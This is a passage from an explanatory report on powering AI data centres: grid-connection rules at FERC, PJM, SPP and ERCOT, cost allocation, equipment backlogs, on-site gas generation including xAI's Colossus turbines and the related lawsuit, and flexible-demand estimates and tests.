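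On 9 October 2026, FERC approved only the registry. Utilities must now report each site with demand of 50 MW or more, including its location, capacity supply and expected growth. FERC rejected the other two measures because the curtailment plan would intrude on states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large loads, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

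In June, FERC itself had asked PJM to create transmission services for customers willing to reduce their demand, so the legal reasoning may seem odd. The likely difference is that those customers would have chosen to accept limits, whereas PJM's plan would have put new large loads without matching capacity first in line for cuts. States traditionally decide which retail customers lose power first.

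FERC had also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor. The monitor had argued in November 2025 that PJM should connect large new data centres only when it had enough transmission and generation to serve them reliably. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports that FERC preferred to handle the issues in other proceedings. PJM therefore did not get authority to refuse data centres for lack of generation, or to cut their supply before other customers'.

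State regulators will have to decide which customers lose power first in an emergency. Commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should be cut off before ordinary customers, but that the states should write the rules. PJM serves customers in 13 states and Washington, D.C., so it could end up with several different sets of rules.

Days after the rejection, the Energy Department issued an emergency order for PJM, effective from 13 to 16 October. It allowed the grid operator to direct power plants to run and, as a last resort, to use backup generators. The episode shows that the region can run short of power outside the summer and winter peaks, but it is weak evidence about data centres because the immediate causes were unusually warm weather and planned maintenance.

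The grid operators filed their proposals in the June proceedings on 16 November, about three months after the original 60-day deadline. PJM now wants to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). A data centre and its power plant would then not have to wait for two reviews in a row. A year is much longer than the Southwest Power Pool's 90 days, but it would be a clear improvement if PJM kept to it.

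Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for customers who bring their own capacity. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the changes as sweeping. FERC's decisions on these proposals should show whether it objected in October only to PJM's design or to bring-your-own-capacity rules in general.

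### The Southwest Power Pool's faster route

FERC has already approved two Southwest Power Pool (SPP) procedures that other regions may copy. In the June order to PJM, FERC called SPP's recent work on large loads "innovative and proactive."

One procedure is for data centres that bring their own generation. The utility submits the data centre and the planned power plants together, and SPP aims to complete the study in 90 days. If a 500 MW data centre is next to a 500 MW plant and both run at full power, the surrounding lines carry little extra electricity. But if the plant fails, the data centre may suddenly need 500 MW from the grid. SPP therefore has to study both situations to find out which upgrades are needed.

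The other procedure, conditional service, is for customers that want to connect before the grid can serve them fully. They accept that SPP may curtail their supply when transmission or generation is short. This is similar to PJM's interim service for co-located data centres, but SPP does not require the data centre to connect directly to a power plant.

The 90-day target covers only the study. The customer still has to get its plant built, and either wait for any grid upgrades or accept conditional service.

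### Texas: a new law, batch studies and a pause

FERC has little authority over ERCOT, the main Texas grid, because it lies within one state and has only limited links to neighbouring grids. Texas can therefore set most of its own rules for large loads.

Besides the fees and disclosures described earlier, Senate Bill 6 requires large customers connecting after 2025 to have equipment that allows their supply to be cut during a power shortage. The Texas legislature could impose this condition because it has authority over retail electricity service, which PJM lacks.

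ERCOT's first batch study, called Batch Zero, involves these steps:

1. The developer declares that the project meets the entry conditions and posts financial security.
2. ERCOT checks documents such as leases, property deeds and permits.
3. ERCOT decides how to classify the project for the study.
4. ERCOT studies the projects together to determine how much power each could receive.

Most large loads had to post $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A 1 GW project would post $50 million, compared with a minimum study fee of $100,000 under Senate Bill 6. The $50 million is only about 0.5% of the construction cost at the Dallas prices quoted earlier, but it makes speculative requests much more expensive.

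National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules under which a developer who withdrew a project would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of the remaining security. On a $50 million deposit, the developer could lose at least $40 million. Many objected to this rule, and a high penalty could backfire by giving developers a reason to keep weak projects in the queue.

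On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the ERCOT grid and paused further approvals until the audit was complete. As a result, ERCOT missed its 7 August deadline for classifying projects. It had planned to verify projects during the study, but now has to finish verifying them before the study starts.

The pause has three main exemptions, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026):

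- data centres under construction that already have approval to connect
- data centres that generate their own power and do not need the grid
- data centres in parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid

The first exemption was initially less clear. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* reported that ERCOT would not let any data centre energise until verification was complete. Houston Public Media's account is probably more reliable because it came after a later regulatory meeting, but a developer close to energisation would want written confirmation.

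The pause was still in force in mid-September, and ERCOT planned to present the final results in December. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that the survey covers 461 data centres and has about 130 questions on subjects such as water, power supply, public subsidies and ownership. ERCOT will keep individual answers confidential but may publish a report card on deficient responses.

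ERCOT provisionally accepted 362 large loads into Batch Zero, with requests totalling 191.8 GW, and excluded 373 projects requesting more than 300 GW. The deposit and entry conditions have therefore removed well over half of the requested capacity from this round, though some excluded developers are disputing the decision. The remaining requests still total more than twice the grid's record demand, so ERCOT will probably have to offer many projects less power than they requested, or offer it later.

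### Who should pay?

Developers, consumer advocates and states mostly agree that a data centre should pay for a substation that only it uses. They disagree more about who should pay for lines that also serve other customers and for new power plants that serve the whole region.

A simplified example shows why the dispute over lines is difficult. Suppose a utility spends $900 million a year on transmission and has a peak demand of 9 GW. It charges customers in proportion to their demand at the peak, so they pay $100 a year for each kilowatt. A 1 GW data centre then asks to connect.

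| What happens | Yearly transmission cost | Peak demand | Charge per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $900 million | 9 GW | $100 |
| Upgrades add $50 million; the site draws 1 GW | $950 million | 10 GW | $95 |
| Upgrades add $50 million; the site draws 0.5 GW | $950 million | 9.5 GW | $100 |
| Upgrades add $50 million; the site never opens | $950 million | 9 GW | $106 |
| Upgrades add $200 million; the site draws 1 GW | $1,100 million | 10 GW | $110 |

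The developers' best argument is the one in the second row, that a large customer can lower everyone's charges by sharing the cost of the existing grid. Shared lines may also serve other customers for decades, so charging one data centre for the whole upgrade could make it subsidise its neighbours. Developers can also argue that a data centre with its own plant, or one that agrees to use less of the grid, should not pay the same as a customer that requires full service. FERC accepted much of this reasoning in its co-location order, arguing that limited service would reduce upgrades and lower costs for all customers.

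Advocates for household customers can point to the last two rows to argue that families did not ask for the upgrade and cannot bear the risk that a technology company will change its plans. A data centre may also draw much less power than its connection allows, as most American ones do. Commissioner Judy Chang supported a minimum charge so that large loads would pay for relying on the transmission system even if they used little of it. Ohio's consumer advocate has separately complained to FERC about the rising cost of local transmission projects.

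The advocates' case is even stronger for generation. In a capacity auction, a data centre's new demand can raise the price that all buyers pay, so other customers' bills can rise even if their own demand has not changed and the data centre pays its bill in full. In a region that buys 150,000 MW of capacity, a price increase of $10 per megawatt-day would cost customers about $550 million a year.

The states, by contrast, are concerned that a regional grid operator can send them costs that arose in another state, even though they control retail prices and answer to voters for electricity bills. They want PJM to assign these costs to the areas where data centres are growing, so that state regulators can charge the data centres. Virginia took a step in this direction in July 2026 with its instruction to Dominion on direct charges. The governors of all 13 PJM states have also committed to steering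 the cost of emergency capacity purchases towards new data centres that have neither secured their own capacity nor agreed to curtailment.

Those purchases are the largest current test of the principle. PJM wants to buy up to 6,831 MW of new capacity, under contracts of up to 15 years, to cover the shortfall in its July auction. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* gives a cap of $555 per megawatt-day on the average price. At that price, the full amount would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years.

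FERC accepted the basic design on 29 September 2026 but suspended it for five months, mainly because of doubts about who would pay. PJM planned to divide the cost among utility areas according to their expected growth in demand. FERC worried that this measure might miss data centres already included in PJM's baseline forecast. An area with many such data centres could then appear to be growing slowly and pay too little.

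The Energy Department sided with FERC. It wants PJM to track whether projects open, shrink or disappear, so that the customers responsible for the costs pay them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). PJM said it would file a revised plan by 29 October, without waiting for the full hearing.

The advocates and the states have the better argument on generation. 1,000 MW of this capacity would cost about $200 million a year at the price cap, which is only about 2% of the cost of building a 1 GW campus at Dallas prices, excluding chips. Developers would still have a fair complaint if they had to pay for the region's new plants after bringing enough capacity of their own. PJM proposes to buy less capacity when new loads have contracts for new capacity, which partly addresses this complaint.

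A cost recovery agreement of the kind FERC requested could protect other customers from transmission costs if a data centre never opened. But the agreement would be between PJM, the transmission owner and the eligible customer, which is usually a utility. Households could still pay unless the state also requires the data centre to reimburse that utility.

### Ireland and Great Britain

Ireland has gone further than the American federal rules. Data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and for several years the grid operator largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025, the national regulator allowed connections to resume but required new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity they request. They must also arrange for new Irish renewable projects to cover 80% of their annual use, and have several years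 to reach that level. These requirements are a stricter version of the bring-your-own-capacity rule that FERC rejected in PJM. Ireland can impose them more easily because one national regulator oversees both the grid and the retail market.

Great Britain has focused on its queue for grid connections. In April 2025, the energy regulator Ofgem approved a system that gives priority to projects that are ready to proceed and, for most power plants, fit the government's energy plans. Data centres connecting to the transmission grid had to show that they were ready, for instance by securing land, but faced no comparable test of whether the country needed them. They generally pay for equipment that only they use, while customers across the country share the cost of wider grid reinforcement. British households therefore face some of the same risk as American ones if the grid expands for data centres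 that never connect.

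## Equipment shortages and power plants built on site

New rules can shorten grid-connection studies and settle who pays, but utilities still have to buy transformers and someone has to build power plants. Transformers and power plant equipment come from a small number of factories with orders for years ahead. Developers who cannot wait are building their own power plants, often with small gas turbines, which arrive sooner than large ones.

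### How long the equipment takes

A site that connects to the transmission grid needs transformers to lower the voltage and switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate faulty equipment. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, give these approximate delivery times:

| Equipment | Months from order to delivery |
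|---|---|
| Batteries with inverters | 9–15 |
| High-voltage disconnect switches | 10–18 |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 12–57 |
| Main substation transformers | 36–52 |

Other estimates for transformers are lower. Quartz cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those at power plants in the second quarter of 2025. Latitude Media (2026) gives 80 to 120 weeks for large transformers generally, but three to six years for some transmission units. Transformer size probably explains much of the difference. Ghosh and colleagues refer to a 345 kV unit that can carry about 300 MW. A 1 GW site would need five of them to keep running at full power with one out of service.

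The queues for large gas turbines, which burn gas to spin a generator, are even longer. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that GE Vernova had 116 GW of orders and reservations in mid-2026, up from 62 GW nine months earlier (GE Vernova, 2025), and had already sold more than half of its 2031 production. The company shipped 3 GW in the latest quarter and signed up another 20 GW. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW and a wait of about three years, while Mitsubishi had a backlog of 32 to 35 GW.

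These backlogs cover customers worldwide, including ordinary utilities. GE Vernova's 116 GW total includes reservations for production slots, which are less certain than orders. Even so, building all of it would take almost six years at the company's present capacity of 20 GW a year.

Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to reach 30 GW a year in 2030, and Jaffe quotes an analyst who thinks this depends on further firm orders. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity but does not intend to double its orders straight away. A turbine factory takes decades to earn back its cost, and the companies remember the early 2000s, when an American boom in gas plants ended and orders collapsed. They also depend on suppliers of specialised parts, such as blades that can withstand very hot gas.

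Transformer makers face similar risks. Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage to last well into the 2030s, even though prices for power transformers have risen 77% since 2019. The United States imports about 80% of its power transformers, so tariffs can raise the cost further without quickly increasing domestic production.

### How PJM ran short of generation

The same delays make it hard for a region to add power plants when demand rises. In its capacity auctions, PJM tries to secure enough supply that a shortage would occur only about once in ten years. It counts each plant at less than its maximum output to allow for the chance that the plant will be unavailable when the risk of a shortage is highest.

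For the year beginning in June 2028, PJM needed 156,013 MW of this discounted capacity but obtained only 149,182 MW, which left the 6,831 MW shortfall mentioned earlier (PJM, 2026). The total obtained includes plants that some utilities had set aside for their own customers. PJM's reserve margin, the amount by which total plant capacity exceeds forecast peak demand, was 14.7%, below its 20% target. PJM could still get through the year without blackouts, but it would have less protection against a heatwave or several plant failures at once.

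PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows how quickly conditions changed:

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Value of capacity bought | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

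PJM's latest auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, despite an elevenfold price increase. One reason is that the auction was held about 23 months before the delivery year, which is less than the wait for a large turbine. Sellers offered 139,595 MW in total, so PJM would have been short even if it had accepted every offer.

The latest price was also at a cap that PJM had agreed with the region's governors. PJM simulated the auction without the cap and got a price of about $555, at which customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for only 77 MW of extra capacity. The simulation used the offers that sellers had made, so it cannot show whether higher prices would bring more investment over several years. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) blames uncertainty about data-centre growth and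 possible changes to the market rules. These factors could all matter in the long run, but no price would have produced many new plants by 2028.

Data centres are a major cause of the high prices. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that they were responsible for $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion, or 38%. Over four auctions, he put their share at $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion. The $6.3 billion is about $94 for each of the 67 million people in PJM's region. Household costs would differ, because businesses pay part of the bill and some utilities have their own plants or fixed-price contracts.

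Bowring's office made these estimates by comparing auction results with and without demand from existing and expected data centres, so they depend on forecasts that may be wrong. In November 2026, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought that PJM's planned emergency purchase could shrink from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If so, much of the shortage came from data centres that would not have opened on time. But PJM had already set the 2028/29 price using the higher forecast.

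PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, would prefer new data centres to bring their own new generation. Under its *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (2026), data centres that did not would rely on a separate auction. According to the National Law Review, plants bought through PJM's own emergency scheme would have until 2032/33 to open. That is too late for a developer who wants to run chips in 2028.

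### Ways to generate power on site

The table compares the main choices. Sizes and delivery times for turbines, engines and batteries come from Ghosh and colleagues. The costs are rough calculations, not market quotes, and exclude staff and maintenance. They assume gas at $4 per million British thermal units (Btu) and a yearly charge of 10% of the purchase price to cover interest and wear. They also assume purchase prices per kilowatt of $2,000 for turbines and engines, $4,000 for fuel cells, $1,200 for solar panels and $10,000 for a new reactor.

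| Source | Typical unit | Time to first power | Rough cost per MWh | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–24 months | $50–60 | Gas supply and air permits |
| Reciprocating engine | 5–18 MW | Up to 24 months | $50–60 | Many machines to maintain |
| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW per module | Roughly 1–2 years | $70 | High purchase price |
| Battery | About 6 MWh per container | 9–15 months | $14, plus the electricity stored | Needs another source to charge it |
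| Solar | Any size | Roughly 1–2 years | $55 | No power at night |
| Restarted reactor | About 800 MW | Several years | Depends on repairs | Very few suitable plants |
| New large reactor | About 1,100 MW | 10 years or more | $130 | Construction time and cost |

Small turbines are popular because they arrive largely assembled. Some 30 MW models come on trailers and can be ready within a day of reaching the site, though the customer may have waited two years for delivery. They use more gas per unit of electricity than a large combined-cycle plant, which generates extra electricity from its exhaust heat.

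Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, much as a car engine burns petrol. They start in minutes and can change their output quickly. Ghosh and colleagues suggest combining six 38 MW turbines with 20 engines to produce 340 MW, so that the developer does not depend on one type of machine.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog. This makes air permits easier to get. Fuel cells still emit carbon dioxide when they run on natural gas.

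An off-grid AI site almost always needs batteries alongside its generators to absorb the rapid power swings described earlier. A gigawatt of turbines can raise its output by only 100 to 150 MW a minute at the rates Ghosh and colleagues give, while a battery responds in about a tenth of a second. The paper's simulations suggest that turbines and batteries together can reliably supply a site without the grid.

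Solar power is cheap during the day, but even in a sunny place a panel averages only about a quarter of its maximum output. A site drawing 1 GW around the clock would therefore need at least 4 GW of panels. Storing 15 hours of supply would take 2,500 battery containers, costing about $750 million at the typical current price of $50 per kilowatt-hour. That much storage would cover a night but not several cloudy days, so developers of most large sites would still want gas.

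Nuclear plants provide steady power and emit no smog-forming gases, but they rarely help a developer who needs power soon. The newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, took more than a decade to build. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker, but few are in good enough condition. Amazon has instead built a campus connected to the existing Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an example of the co-location described earlier.

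Many developers see gas as a temporary measure. Ghosh and colleagues describe a plan in which turbines and batteries power the first buildings from about month 24. They feed the buildings directly at medium voltage, so the site can open before its main transformers arrive. The developer installs the transformers by about month 36 and connects to the grid between months 48 and 60. It then removes some turbines and keeps the rest as backup. The transformer date is rather optimistic, because the paper itself gives delivery times of 36 to 52 months.

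### Why a site without the grid needs spare units

The failure of one generator hardly affects a grid with thousands of them, but an isolated site loses a noticeable share of its supply. Suppose an off-grid site needs 300 MW and buys 38 MW turbines. Eight turbines produce 304 MW, which is just enough if they all work. But if each one is out of service 5% of the time for repairs or maintenance, at least one will be unavailable about a third of the time.

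| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Extra units | Hours a year with too little power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 304 MW | 0 | 2,948 |
| 9 | 342 MW | 1 | 624 |
| 10 | 380 MW | 2 | 101 |
| 11 | 418 MW | 3 | 14 |
| 12 | 456 MW | 4 | 2 |

The developer needs three spare turbines, or 38% more capacity, to cut shortages to 14 hours a year. Larger turbines make this more expensive. With 150 MW turbines, one spare would add 50% to the capacity and still leave 64 hours of shortage a year. Small turbines may therefore suit an off-grid site even if large ones are cheaper per megawatt.

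The calculation assumes that turbines fail independently, but a break in the gas supply would stop them all, however many spares the site had. Batteries could cover a short break. A site that trains models could also pause some work, which is often cheaper than buying a fourth spare turbine.

### Colossus and Colossus 2

Elon Musk's xAI has used temporary turbines on a larger scale than any other well-known developer. It opened its first Colossus data centre in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not immediately supply the whole site, so the company brought in portable gas turbines and ran them before it had an air permit. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines there, despite opposition from residents and environmental groups.

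The company used the same approach for Colossus 2, a much larger data centre in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, with a power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026), the company plans to install about 860,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips across four Colossus buildings, and Musk has said that Colossus 2 will have around 1.2 million Blackwell-generation chips by the end of 2026. At the 3.1 kW per chip estimated earlier for a similar system, 860,000 chips would need about 2.7 GW and 1.2 million about 3.7 GW.

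In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would not need permits. It regarded them as mobile because they sat on trailers, and as temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI installed the first group between August and December. By April 2026, the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW.

The plant had grown to 69 temporary turbines by July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to a count by state regulators reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026). Tom's Hardware gives 59 turbines for the same month, but Gaffney's figure is more convincing because it comes from the regulators. It implies that the newer turbines average about 30 MW, compared with 18 MW for the first 27, which fits the sizes of portable turbines on the market. Even with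 no turbines held in reserve, 1,775 MW would power only about 570,000 chips.

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. It argued that the companies had built a power plant without the necessary permits. It estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit these amounts each year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026):

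- 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides
- 580 tons of carbon monoxide
- 180 tons of fine particles, which can damage the lungs and heart
- 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer

These are the NAACP's estimates of what the turbines could emit, and no court has ruled on them. Its lawyers also give a higher estimate, more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. The two estimates are compatible if the higher one covers the enlarged plant, which has more than three times the capacity. Residents also complain about noise, and Gaffney describes a constant drone in nearby homes despite a $7 million sound wall.

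In June 2026, the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's pollution case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The court refused the department's request on 19 October. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit.

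On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown also rejected the company's bid to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under the relevant rules and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling removes the company's main defence, but it does not decide the whole case or order the turbines to stop. In early November, the court had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could restrict the plant before a trial.

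The company, now part of SpaceX, said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year. By then the first turbines had reached the 12-month limit the state regulator described, so the company would have needed a new plan even without the lawsuit. SpaceX has also begun making turbine blades itself to speed up the supply of generators.

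### Why developers pay more for on-site power

An on-site plant can cost much more than the table above shows if the developer needs it only until the site gets a grid connection. A turbine that costs $2,000 per kilowatt adds about $23 to each MWh at an annual capital charge of 10%. If the developer uses it for only three years and cannot sell it afterwards, the purchase price alone adds $76 per MWh, a little over $50 more, before counting any spare turbines.

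A premium of $50 per MWh is small compared with the cost of the hardware. A 1 GW site running at full load uses 8.76 million MWh a year, so the premium adds about $438 million to its annual power bill. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a 1 GW site at $37.9 billion. Written off over five years, that cost is about $7.6 billion a year, or 17 times the premium.

Waiting is more expensive. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. A 1 GW site would therefore lose $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue if it opened a year late.

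| For a 1 GW site | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of electricity at $50 per MWh | $0.44 billion |
| Capital cost, written off over five years | $7.6 billion |
| Revenue lost by waiting | $10–12 billion |

Profit is a fairer measure of the loss than revenue, which overstates it because a developer who expects a delay can order the chips later and avoid most of the costs. If electricity costs $100 per MWh including the premium, the site spends about $0.9 billion a year on it. Subtracting this and the capital cost from annual revenue leaves $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion, before staff and other expenses. Opening one year earlier would therefore pay for three and a half to eight years of the premium.

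This conclusion depends heavily on Cleanview's estimate. If revenue were $7.5 million per megawatt, the site would not cover its capital cost even with free electricity. On-site power makes sense for a developer with a tenant ready to pay, and much less sense for one still looking for customers. A developer that already has the chips has an even stronger reason to hurry, because the chips lose value whether or not they are running.

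The same figures suggest that fines alone would not deter a company from running turbines without permits. In the Southaven case, the NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation and imposed the maximum, the fine would be about $1.2 billion a year. At Cleanview's rates, 495 MW could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year. An order to shut the turbines down would threaten the company much more than the fines.

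### Turbine queues, gas pipelines and pollution

On-site generation avoids the grid queue, but the developer may have to wait for turbines instead. A company that ordered a large GE Vernova turbine today might wait until 2031, by which time the grid connection could be ready. Small turbines still arrive much sooner, in 18 to 24 months, but this advantage may not last if many more developers order them.

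Data centres may also be taking turbines from other buyers. According to Jaffe, the head of Siemens Energy said that demand from American data centres had led many other customers to postpone their decisions. Manufacturers should eventually build more turbines, but in the next few years this harms other electricity users, such as cities that need new power plants.

Gas supply can be the next limit. At 40% efficiency, a 1 GW plant burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. Ten such plants would use the full capacity of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a large line from West Virginia to Virginia. The pipeline opened in 2024, seven years after federal regulators approved it, so a site that needs a new long-distance pipeline could wait as long as one that needs a new power line. On-site gas is much more attractive near an existing pipeline with spare capacity. The developer also needs a contract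 that guarantees delivery in winter, when homes need gas for heating.

The objection about pollution is harder to answer. A 1 GW gas plant running all year emits roughly 3 to 4.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Using grid power would not avoid all of these emissions, because some of that power also comes from gas and coal. Local pollution is a separate problem, since a plant next to a data centre may be much closer to homes than the power stations it replaces. In Southaven, residents live with the noise and exhaust.

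Developers can afford to reduce this harm. Catalytic equipment can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust, and a site can also use fuel cells or place its turbines farther from homes. Even an extra $10 per MWh for cleaner equipment would cost a 1 GW site only about $88 million a year. The permit process may delay the project, which would cost the developer much more, but it is also how regulators decide what controls a plant needs before people nearby breathe its exhaust.

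## Faster connection for data centres that can cut their demand

Building a power plant on site avoids the grid queue, but the developer has to order turbines, contract for gas and burn it near people's homes. A developer can instead ask for an earlier grid connection in return for using less power when the grid is busiest. Utilities build lines and power plants to meet demand in a few peak hours a year, usually during a heatwave or cold spell, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) found that average demand on the large American grids was 53% of peak demand.

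In the earlier example of an area with two 500 MW lines, a 200 MW data centre failed the load study because peak demand would have reached 550 MW with one line out of service. It would pass if the utility could count on it to cut its demand by 50 MW whenever a line failed at the peak. It could then connect without waiting for a third line, and the obligation could end once the utility had built one. Under the non-firm services described earlier, a data centre makes this kind of commitment by contract.

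### The 76 GW estimate

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could take 76 GW of new load if the new customers accepted a curtailment rate of 0.25%. That load is about 10% of the country's peak demand and falls between the forecasts of 50 GW and 100 GW given earlier for American AI demand in 2030.

The 0.25% is a share of annual energy use. A 1 GW site running at full power all year would use 8,760 GWh, and the grid would withhold about 22 GWh of that. This equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours, nearly 1% of the year, and average roughly a quarter of the site's power. Song and colleagues incorrectly describe the 0.25% as a share of peak demand.

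| Share of the new load's maximum yearly energy that the grid withholds | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which account for 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed each area could meet demand up to its summer and winter records from those years. They then added the same number of megawatts to every hour, counted any demand above the seasonal record as curtailment, and looked for the addition at which curtailment averaged 0.25%.

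Suppose a region's record demand is 100 GW and it adds 10 GW of data centres. When other customers use 85 GW, the total is 95 GW and the data centres can run at full power. When other customers use 93 GW, the data centres must cut their demand by 3 GW to keep the total at 100 GW. If other customers reach 100 GW again, the data centres must cut all 10 GW.

The average cut is a poor guide to how much power a site must be able to cut. At the 0.25% rate, a data centre that could cut only a quarter of its power would meet the requirement in 50 of the 85 hours a year when cuts are needed. In about 12 of those hours, a site would have to cut more than half. These figures are averages over nine years and 22 areas, and a year with extreme weather would be worse.

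The estimate's largest omission is the transmission network. It assumes power can flow freely from any plant to any customer within each area, but a gigawatt site can overload nearby lines even when the region has plenty of generation. Norris and colleagues warn that their results do not show how much load could connect without new lines. The estimate also leaves out limits on how quickly power plants can start or change their output.

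In other ways the estimate is cautious. It leaves out the reserve plants that grid operators keep above record demand, and it assumes that new customers draw full power at all times. But PJM's reserves have since fallen below target, and any new factory or electric heating would use the same spare capacity. The regional figures are also small compared with the queues. At the 0.25% rate, the estimate for PJM is 13.3 GW, less than half of the 30 GW of data-centre growth that PJM expects by 2030. The estimate for ERCOT is 6.5 GW, while the projects in Batch Zero total 191.8 GW.

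### How a data centre reduces its draw

Operators can combine several methods:

- **Capping chip power.** Software sets a lower power limit on each GPU, which then runs more slowly. This takes effect within seconds.
- **Delaying jobs.** Training software regularly saves its progress at checkpoints, so an operator can pause a run and resume it later. Large batches of work that no user is waiting for can also be done at night.
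- **Moving work elsewhere.** The operator sends users' requests to a data centre in a region where the grid is less busy. That data centre needs spare chips.
- **Batteries.** A battery supplies part of the site for a few hours while the computers continue at full speed. The operator has to recharge it before the next cut.
- **Generators.** On-site engines or turbines can do the same for as long as they have fuel, but pollution rules often limit how long backup diesel generators may run.

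Batteries are affordable for cuts of average length. Supplying a whole 1 GW site for 1.7 hours takes 1,700 MWh of storage. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (Butt, Fatima and Li, 2026) assumes a cost of about $477 per kilowatt-hour. At that price the battery would cost $810 million, or about 2% of the site's $37.9 billion capital cost. At the price of $50 per kilowatt-hour used earlier for containers, it would cost $85 million. A ten-hour cut would need almost six times as much storage, so a developer might prefer to slow some of the computing as well.

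### Tests on working clusters

Google has reduced non-urgent computing at some of its data centres when local grids were under stress, but there are few published measurements from AI chips. In one trial, software cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a later five-day test in London on a 130 kW cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

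National Grid, which runs transmission lines in Britain, and EPRI sent the cluster 22 requests, some without warning. These contained more than 200 separate targets for power and speed of change, and the software met all of them. In a replay of a 2019 emergency that followed a lightning strike, the software cut the cluster's power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other runs it cut power by 40% in about a minute. It also held reductions of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours.

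The cluster was adapting existing models, training others and processing batches of requests. The software had no advance information about when jobs would arrive, but it had each job's priority. It slowed or delayed the low-priority jobs, so the high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed. The cluster still lost computing time during the reduction, but the owners of the delayed jobs had marked them as able to wait. A site that uses all its chips to train one large model has no low-priority jobs to delay, so a power cap would slow the entire run.

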